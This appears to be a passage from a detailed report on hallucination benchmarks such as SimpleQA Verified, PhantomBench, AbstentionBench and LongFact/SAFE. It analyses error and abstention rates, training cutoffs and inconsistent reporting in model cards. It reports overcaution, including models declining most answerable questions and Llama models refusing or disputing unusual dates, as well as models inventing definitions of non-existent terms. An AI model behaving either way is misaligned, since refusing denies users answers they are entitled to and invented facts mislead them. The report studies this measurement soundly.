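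Moon's experiment removes both differences by using Kalai and colleagues' wording and short factual questions, but it tests small open models. The main group has 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. As the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, their average abstention rate fell from 24% to 19%, although the rule requires it to rise. The remaining difference is the models, and larger ones may follow such a rule better. Moon tested no models above 32 billion parameters and doesn't extend the conclusion to leading models.

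The wording of the rule had a much greater effect than the threshold did. The table shows average abstention rates for the 12 models on the same 500 questions. The threshold is 75% in every row but the last.

| Instruction | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| The same, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
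| Penalty of 3 points for a mistake | 24% |
| Paraphrase that lists the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Paraphrase that says to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

Models abstained most by far, at 91%, when the prompt included the line offering "I abstain" as a reply. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following the rule, and two teams that state the same penalty in different words can get very different hallucination rates from the same model.

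Moon also compared decisions question by question. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 75%, unless the instruction has changed its estimate of being right. OLMo 3, one of the 12 models, made at least one such reversal across five thresholds on about 40% of questions. Most of the models did little better when Moon supplied the probability, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In that test, Moon gave each model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 60%, and the scoring rule. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

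Finished models lack an adjustable threshold for answering. In principle, stating a penalty for errors could provide one and let testers plot a whole trade-off curve for each model. These results suggest that this works only partly for leading models and hardly at all for small ones. Testers can check whether it works for a given model by stating several penalties and seeing whether the attempt rate falls as the penalty rises.

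### Unstated stakes and hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capacity of an elevator doesn't add that a mistake would lose nine points. The model has to infer that an error here would be more serious than a wrong guess at an acronym, and a test with stated scoring doesn't measure that skill. The ordinary prompt is better for predicting what users will encounter, and GPT-5-mini's 20.8% is more informative for that purpose than its 76.7%. The stated rule is better for comparing what two models know, or for testing whether they can adjust their caution on request.

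Hedged responses are also a problem because many fit none of the three classes well. "I would guess 1912, but please check" may be useful to someone who needs 90% certainty, because they would know not to rely on the date. A grader that counts it as an attempt will still deduct nine points if the date is wrong.

Moon's data show that the measured abstention rate can depend heavily on the method used to identify abstentions. With Kalai and colleagues' wording, the main grader, a language model, classed about 20% of responses as abstentions. More than a third of these had no phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, a version of OLMo 3, the grader counted 20% of responses as abstentions, while a simple rule that searched the first sentence for such phrases counted 1%.

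## SimpleQA Verified: how question errors and prompts change the score

SimpleQA counts some correct answers as errors. This can happen when the reference answer is wrong or when two websites give different dates for the same event. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google rebuilt the benchmark to remove such questions and fix several other problems. Their version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Google has since used it to present new Gemini models, while Epoch AI runs it with its own prompt, so scores labelled SimpleQA Verified don't all measure the same thing.

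### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Besides wrong reference answers, SimpleQA Verified found many near-duplicate questions. 119 questions (2.7% of the set) ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that knows little about Colombian local history could lose almost three points because of a single gap in its knowledge. Others ask in which episode of *South Park* something happens. Many questions also came from the same web pages, presumably because a writer can quickly get several questions out of one good source. Too many answers were dates or names, and too many questions were about science and technology.

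The table shows how many questions each step removed. The last column gives the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the remaining questions.

| Step | Removed | Left | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4% |
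| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous or disputed questions (non-numeric) | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove questions with disputed numbers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove easy questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

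The researchers removed 3,326 questions, only 145 of them because their answers were in doubt. To find these 145, they compared the reference answers with the original source pages and with answers from models that could search the web. They corrected some other reference answers instead of dropping the questions. Another 809 of the removed questions had nothing wrong with them, but they came from sites that restrict AI crawlers, and their answers might appear on very few other sites.

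Removing disputed questions and accepting ranges raised Gemini's F-score by 4.4 points, from 54.0% to 58.4%. In the last step, the team removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, to leave developers as much room for improvement as before, and the score fell to 55.6%. This final score is within half a point of Gemini's original one, so comparing only those two scores would understate the effect of the faults.

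SimpleQA Verified also favored hard questions at earlier steps. When choosing between similar questions, it preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This probably puts those models, and perhaps their close relatives, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's F-score is 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 score 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, and o4-mini scores 2.9 points higher. The scores of the three Gemini 2.5 models changed by 1.4 points at most. A gap of a few points between developers' models could therefore come from the selection of questions. The smaller set also gives less precise scores. At an error rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with its 1,000 questions and 0.8 points with the original 4,326.

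### What a 3% fault rate does

OpenAI had checked the original questions before publishing them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and 5.6% of these answers did not match the reference. When the researchers read the mismatches, they found that half came from mistakes by the trainer or the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, which OpenAI rounds to 3%, came from real faults, such as an ambiguous question or websites that contradict each other. The check can't detect a fault that misled all three trainers in the same way, such as an error on a web page they all relied on.

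Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong and that models never match them. If a model answers every question and is really wrong on a share e of them, its measured error rate is

0.97 × e + 0.03

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of measured errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 4% | 6.9% | 42% |

The faults hardly matter for a model that is wrong half the time, but they account for more than two fifths of the measured errors of a model that is wrong on 4% of questions. They also make good models look more alike. Halving the true error rate from 4% to 2% would lower the measured rate by only 28%, to 4.9%. Even a perfect model would appear to be wrong 3% of the time. These figures are upper limits on the faults' effect, because a right answer to a question with two defensible answers may still be marked correct.

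Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 questions for disputed answers and removed 145, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate. They may have applied a stricter standard, but their preference for hard questions must also have raised the share of faulty ones, since models nearly always fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 3% of questions are faulty, and three models all fail every faulty question and 30% of the sound ones. Faulty questions then make up 3 / (3 + 29.1), or about 9%, of the questions that all three fail. Any benchmark that selects questions because models get them wrong has this problem, including the original SimpleQA.

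### A more tolerant grader

To find weaknesses in the grading prompt, the team had the grader assess each response ten times and then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. Numerical answers were a common cause of this variation. The old prompt required a match to the last significant figure of the reference answer. An answer of 2,111,532 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 counted as wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new prompt gives the grader an acceptable range for each question. Small counts still have to match exactly, but the margin is about 1% for most medium-sized numbers and about 5% for most numbers above 10,000.

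This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points. Gemini answers almost every question, so that corresponds to about 20 more answers marked correct. Only about 200 questions have numeric answers, so the old rule had probably marked a correct answer wrong on one in ten of them.

Other changes affect the boundary between errors and abstentions. The grader now ignores additional information unless it contradicts the reference answer. If a response mentions several candidate answers, the grader judges the one the response settles on. If the response settles on none, it counts as an abstention, so the guesses earn no point but aren't counted as an error. A single word can also turn an error into an abstention. If the reference answer is 120,000, the prompt classes "100k" as incorrect and "around 100k" as not attempted.

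### Google's score and Epoch AI's score

Haas and colleagues ask the questions without pressing the model to answer, and they rank models by F-score. They also publish accuracy and the attempt rate, which readers can use to calculate the share of wrong answers.

| Model | F-score | Accuracy | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate over attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44.1% |
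| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2% | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gives more than four times as many wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4 answers, it is correct about as often as GPT-5 is when it answers.

Epoch AI uses the same 1,000 questions but measures how many a model can answer correctly if it has to try. After each question, Epoch AI tells the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test", that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and that it should give its best guess. Epoch AI then reports plain accuracy, which it considers easier to interpret than the F-score.

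Epoch AI added this instruction on August 27, 2026, after trying nine wordings on 12 models, and retired its older scores. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's accuracy therefore couldn't have been higher than 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

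The two methods can be compared on the original SimpleQA, where Kalai and colleagues tested six models with an ordinary prompt and again with an instruction to guess. The F-scores here are calculated from their results.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | F-score, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 51% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 50% | 49% |
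| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 21% | 20% |

For all six models, the F-score under the ordinary prompt is within about two points of the accuracy that the model reaches when it has to guess. The formula for the F-score explains why, since it can be rearranged as

F = accuracy + (F / 2) × share of questions abstained from

The F-score therefore treats each abstention as a guess with an F / 2 chance of being right. When a model is told to guess, the actual results of its guesses replace this assumed credit. GPT-5-mini's F-score implies that about 12% of the withheld guesses would be right, but about 9% were, so its F-score is slightly too high as a forecast of its score when told to guess. Claude's F-score corresponds to 22%, and the actual figure was 27%.

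The two scores are close even though GPT-5-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers when told to guess. Google's method tests how a model behaves when it is free to abstain, but the F-score alone doesn't show how many false answers the model gives. Epoch AI's method tests knowledge. Models almost never abstain under its prompt, so the error rate is roughly 100% minus the accuracy and doesn't measure how often a model would guess without being told to.

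### One percentage in the Gemini model cards

When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind published a single SimpleQA Verified figure for each model: 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It labelled the row "Parametric knowledge" without specifying whether the figures were F-scores or accuracies. In a post the next month, Google DeepMind (2025) called the two Gemini figures "accuracy".

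The distinction barely matters for the Gemini models, which answer almost everything, but it matters a lot for Claude. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 36% of the questions, as it did when Epoch AI asked them without the instruction to guess.

| If 29.3% is the... | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% | 6.7% | 81% |
| F-score | 19.9% | 16.1% | 55% |

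The second reading is more plausible, because Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it attempted in the tests by Haas and colleagues. But a reader needs two outside sources even to judge which reading is more plausible, and one reading implies more than twice as many false answers as the other.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card from March, again gives one percentage per model. Flash-Lite scores 43.3%, GPT-5 mini 9.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 5.5%. In an accompanying note, *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company says that Haiku "consistently refused to answer", so its score depends heavily on how often it abstained. If 5.5% is its accuracy and it abstained from 82% of the questions, guessing on those questions with a 10% chance of being right would have more than doubled its score.

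The card's 9.5% for GPT-5 mini is harder to explain, because Haas and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 17.3% and an F-score of 24.6%. The card's 28.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash agrees with their results. Google ran GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting, where it may have abstained more often, but the card doesn't include the attempt rate, which would show whether it did. Epoch AI attributes such discrepancies between testers to differences in settings, and complains that testers often don't report the prompt they used.

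These cards don't give enough information to calculate any of the three error rates. If Flash-Lite's 43.3% is its accuracy, it could have answered anywhere from none to 56.7% of the questions wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro, an estimate comes from Kalai and colleagues, who ran the model on the original SimpleQA and found that it got 28% of the questions wrong. Google's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, follows the 72.1% score with a claim that the model solves complex problems "with a high degree of reliability", although it probably gave false answers to more than a quarter of the SimpleQA Verified questions.

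Several other Gemini cards that Google DeepMind published in 2026 omit the test: Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July), and Gemini 3.7 Flash (August). The August card reports an overall score of 56 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but readers can't work out a hallucination rate from that score.

### How much room is left

In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led SimpleQA Verified with 77.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 72.9% and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max with 67.5%, according to a list of top benchmark scores on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These scores predate Epoch AI's new prompt, but that hardly matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declined to answer only 2% of the questions without it. Qwen's score is doubtful because Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the test's questions in training.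 Leading models have become more accurate on AA-Omniscience since April, so the best score on SimpleQA Verified has probably risen too.

A model that scores 77.3% could improve by 22.7 points, or by about 20 if 3% of the reference answers are still wrong. The error rate may be lower than 3%, since models with search tools score almost perfectly. But the researchers used such models to decide which questions to keep, which partly explains those high scores.

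A model could also raise its F-score without learning any new facts. If it got 77.3% of the questions right and abstained from the rest, it would give no false answers, and its F-score would be 87%. Epoch AI's version of the test would still give it 77.3%, or slightly more if some of its forced guesses were right.

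## Questions a model cannot answer: training cutoffs and invented entities

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a user asks who won an election held in 2025, a model whose data runs into 2026 should name the winner, but one whose data ends in 2024 should say it doesn't know. The same closed-book question can therefore test recall in one model and abstention in another. Questions about things that don't exist are simpler, because no model should answer them as asked.

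### How a cutoff changes each measure

Suppose two equally careful models take a test of 100 questions, 20 of which concern events between their training cutoffs. On questions about events before its own cutoff, each model gets 60% right and 20% wrong, and abstains on 20%. These rates apply to all 100 questions for the newer model, but to only 80 for the older one. The older model may recognize that the other 20 questions are too recent and abstain on all of them. Or it may treat them like any other question it can't answer correctly, and give a false answer half the time.

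| Measure | Newer model | Older model, abstains on all 20 | Older model, answers 10 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Attempt rate | 80% | 64% | 74% |
| Error rate over all questions | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 25% | 25% | 35.1% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 50% | 30.8% | 50% |
| Net score (× 100) | +40 | +32 | +22 |

The older model loses 12 points of accuracy either way, although the two models do equally well on the 80 questions that both could know. If it abstains on all the recent questions, only the error rate over attempted answers remains the same for both models. If it answers half of them, only the error rate over non-correct responses remains the same. The error rate over all questions can rise or fall. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the two groups of questions separately. Results on the 80 older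 questions then give a fair comparison of the models, and results on the 20 recent ones show whether the older model abstains when it cannot know the answer.

To separate the groups, testers need a date for every question. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues estimate a "first answerable date", the month and year when the necessary information first became public. This is better than using the date of the question or its source. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of fact-checking by language models, warns that a claim made after a model's cutoff may concern an event from before it. Some questions, such as how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men, have no clear date.

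Fewer than 2% of the 6,000 original AA-Omniscience questions first became answerable in 2025. A model whose data ended in December 2024 could therefore lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy on these questions. Jackson and colleagues consider that disadvantage fair because it rewards recent knowledge. This makes sense for a customer choosing a model, but less so for a researcher comparing how cautious two models are. The 2% also excludes questions that first became answerable in 2023 or 2024, which a model with an earlier cutoff would miss too. SimpleQA largely avoids the problem for current models because its questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

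### Stated and effective cutoffs

Sorting questions by date works only if testers know when a model's knowledge ends, and a single stated date can mislead them. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. A question about an event in April 2025 falls between the two dates, so a wrong answer could mean either that the training data lacked the fact or that the model didn't retain it. In a 2026 version of Anthropic's *models overview*, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for two others.

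Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that best matches what the model has learned from that source. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

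For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of training text, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. But the RedPajama models best fitted 2019 versions of Wikipedia, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The programs that remove duplicates also miss texts that are nearly identical, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the newest one.

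In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead estimate cutoffs from models' answers, a method that also works for models available only through an API. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between January 2021 and October 2025, checked them by hand, and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A grader scores each answer from 0 (nothing in common with the reference answer) to 2 (a full match), and an algorithm searches for dates at which the average score drops sharply.

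| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The cutoff dates in the models' own answers are the least reliable in the table. Grok 4's is about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's is two years too early even when compared with the detected date. The developers' dates are close to the last detected drop for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but ten months after the last detected drop for gpt-oss-120b.

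A model's knowledge can also fade gradually. On the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 1.50 for events in December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. The developer gives the model's cutoff as August 2025. A tester who relied on that date would expect it to answer questions about months of events for which it scored almost nothing.

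Detected cutoff dates can also be too early. A developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even though its training data runs later, and the scores would then drop where the refusals begin. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately for this reason.

### Answers about events after the cutoff

Refusal rates after the training cutoff varied widely between models. After the last detected drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, refused 13%. The prompt for every model included instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, so refusals might well be rarer in ordinary use.

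Pęzik and colleagues don't report a hallucination rate, but a range for it can be calculated from their average scores and refusal rates. For the period after September 2023, gpt-oss-120b refused 32.2% of the questions and answered the other 67.8%. Its average score was 0.19. Assuming that refusals score zero, 9.5% of its responses earned points if each of those got the full 2, or 19% if each got 1. That leaves between 49% and 58% of the questions with an answer that had nothing in common with the reference. The other ranges below come from the same calculation. For Claude Sonnet 4, "before" means February 2023 to December 2024.

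| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Wholly wrong, before | Wholly wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 95% | 0–7% | 0–2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 22–58% | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13% | 64–82% | 73–80% |

These figures don't establish that any of the three models gave more wrong answers per 100 questions after its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 gave very few in either period, because after its cutoff it replaced most of its right answers with refusals. For gpt-oss-120b, the error rate over attempted answers rose from at most 62% to at least 72%. An answer from that model is therefore less likely to be right if the event is recent, even if the error rate over all questions hardly changed.

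Studies that report only accuracy don't distinguish false answers from abstentions. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on items from before 2024 and 49% on the most recent ones. The drop could come from false verdicts, abstentions or both. *TiEBe* (2025), which covers world events, also reports refusals. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, and most models refused more often on the later events.

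A model can also give an outdated answer after learning the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. On one group of merged units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old information in 89% to 100% of their answers when the prompt contained no date. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6% to 70%. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave a date after the reform, those four did so in 0% to 38%. Many of the models that gave old answers by default showed that they knew about the reform when the question named it. Naming the reform in a test question therefore overestimates how well these models would handle a user who types an old address, but leaving it out underestimates what they know.

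Dates in the prompt can cause unnecessary refusals too. The standard prompt format for Meta's Llama models states a cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that Llama models lost accuracy under some unusual dates because they refused questions or disputed the date. Four other model families with a similar cutoff line showed no significant loss. Testers who compare abstention rates should therefore publish their full system prompt, including the date.

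### Things that do not exist

Invented entities remove most of the uncertainty about what a model could have known. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and the pattern of conference names produced "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded every name that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens. Another model then judged whether each response abstained, counting a reply that the thing doesn't exist as an abstention. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't abstain.

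No response to these questions can be correct, so the error rate over all questions equals the error rate over non-correct responses. The error rate over attempted answers is useless here because it is 100% for any model that attempts even one answer.

However, the rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Across six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, it averaged 33.4% for questions about what a name means and 16.2% for questions about whether the thing exists. The table shows results for invented terms only.

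| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |

At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b almost never said that an invented term existed when asked whether it did, but it defined more than half of the terms when the question assumed they existed. Its made-up definitions therefore can't come only from an inability to recognize unfamiliar terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't show this gap on invented names of events, places and creative works, where its error rate was about 29% for both questions.

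Some of the responses scored as errors are debatable. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug, so a model could sensibly infer that the term means skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The scheme counts this answer as an abstention if the model says it is guessing, but as an error if the model states it as a definition. Jung and Gonen also acknowledge that a name missing from Dolma may still refer to something real, especially if it was coined after the collection's 2023 cutoff.

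Abstentions can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) included false information about related things. For example, a response might contain a correct statement that a conference does not exist, followed by an inaccurate description of a similar one.

#### Why the test needs real entities

A model that refuses every question has a 0% hallucination rate on invented entities. Suppose one model abstains on 95% of questions about invented terms and 60% of questions about well-known real ones, while another abstains on 85% and 5%. On the invented terms, the first model hallucinates 5% of the time and the second 15%, so the first looks three times as good. A test without real terms would not show that the first model also withholds most of the answers users could reasonably expect from it.

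Jung and Gonen therefore asked their models the same kinds of question about real things that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained much more often on the invented names than on the real ones, as they should. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which had the best results on the invented names, also tended to abstain more than the other models on the real ones, so part of their advantage may come from a general tendency to decline.

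They also tested rare real things, which appear at most 15 times. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare things and 0.322 with those on common things. This supports using invented names to study how models handle obscure subjects, for which testers often lack reference answers. The two tests still aren't interchangeable, because a model may know a rare fact and should then give it.

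### Equal scores, different abstention

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about real entities drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each answer was meant to be an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter first sorts responses into abstentions, responses that match a description of the entity ("aligned") and responses that don't ("hallucinated"). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had exactly the same share of aligned responses. The last row of the table counts aligned responses as correct.

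| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Error rate over all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Gemma's error rate is about twice Llama's over all questions or over non-correct responses, but only 1.4 times as high over attempted answers. Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment to mean that the models have an equal breadth of knowledge. The results can't quite establish this, because Llama declined 31% of the questions and would probably have got some of them right if it had tried, so it may know more than Gemma. About half of the requested facts in both models' aligned responses were wrong or missing, so an aligned response is not necessarily accurate. The filter agreed with human judgment only 79% of the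 time.

Their accuracy score gives an abstention one of the three points available per question. Abstentions made up more than a third of Llama's 28.9% score. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than either of these two models.

Gemma's results also show that findings on invented names don't necessarily apply to real ones. On PhantomBench's smaller sets, its average hallucination rate over four types of question was about 13% for invented terms and 17% for invented entities, so it declined more than four fifths of the questions. It declined only 2.5% of the time on KGHaluBench's real entities and was wrong about most of them. The form of the request may explain part of the gap, because KGHaluBench's request for a 200-word overview implies that the model has something to report.

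### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Invented names and recent events are only two kinds of unanswerable question. Someone may ask how much medicine to give a dog on a dose of 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning its weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They fall into six groups:

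- questions with no known answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer may have changed since training
- subjective questions
- questions that lack necessary context
- questions whose intent is unclear

Sixteen of the datasets cover general subjects and four cover mathematics and science. For three of those four, the researchers deleted the background from ordinary exam problems and left only the final question.

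They score models by abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counts as abstaining. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the share the model answered anyway, and Jung and Gonen define answering such questions as hallucination. In this wider collection, however, some of those answers are not false statements of fact. For example, a model that takes a firm side on a moral dilemma has failed to abstain but has not invented anything.

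The datasets also include answerable questions, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to check for excessive refusal. They found that models rarely abstained when they should have answered. This result deserves some caution because the judge's instructions include the label that indicates whether abstention is appropriate. Seeing the label could have biased the judge's verdicts toward it, although the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

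Training cutoffs are also a problem for the recent-events questions. A question counts as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after every tested model's training cutoff. If an answer changed in mid-2024 and then stayed the same, the question counts as answerable for all models, including those whose training data ended in 2023.

#### The 24% drop

The paper's best-known finding is that reasoning training reduces abstention "by 24% on average". The figure comes from two pairs of models, each pairing an ordinary model with a version given additional reasoning training. The table also includes two checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning.

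| Comparison | Recall before | Recall after | Change in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% | −20 | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and s1.1 | 71% | 43% | −28 | 75% → 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B, reinforcement learning stage | 67% | 66% | −1 | 79% → 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, reinforcement learning stage | 53% | 51% | −2 | 74% → 75% |

The 24% is the average of 20 and 28, so it is in percentage points. The relative decline in recall is about 35%. The share of unanswerable questions that received an answer rose from 34% to 54% in the first pair and from 29% to 57% in the second.

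These are large effects, and comparing each model with its own starting point rules out differences in size or original training data as the cause. But two pairs are limited evidence about reasoning models in general. Both reasoning versions learned by imitating worked solutions from another model, whereas developers of the leading reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from the Tülu comparison, where recall fell by only 1 or 2 points. Longer reinforcement learning might have a larger effect, but the 24-point change doesn't measure that effect.

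The test procedure may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed the two reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then inserted "Final Answer" before the response. That cue could have encouraged a definite answer where the model would otherwise have asked for the missing information. The researchers found that the models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models.

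Results conflict on whether longer reasoning helps models handle questions they cannot answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. In Jung and Gonen's later test, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium than at low reasoning effort. However, they counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If it ran out more often on the hardest names, excluding those responses would explain part of the improvement.

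Jung and Gonen also report higher rates for reasoning models than for others, but they compare different models rather than matched pairs. Evidence from 2026 models has the same limitation. On Anthropic's prompts about missing files and similar items, Claude Mythos 5 invented the item more often than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to reasoning training.

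## LongFact and SAFE: counting false claims in long answers

A model that writes a biography usually produces several paragraphs, some of which mix true and false claims. A grader who had to mark the whole text right or wrong would fail a mostly accurate biography with one wrong date, just as they would fail an invented life story. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies by ChatGPT and found that even single sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

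FActScore counts claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. In 2024, Google DeepMind extended this approach beyond biographies with a question set called LongFact and an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). GPT-4 wrote all of LongFact's questions, which number in the thousands and cover 38 topics, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*.

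### From a paragraph to a list of claims

SAFE uses a language model for each of these steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Nobody can check a claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" until SAFE replaces those words with *The Devil's Advocate*.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a Google query for each remaining claim, reads the results and searches again, five times by default.
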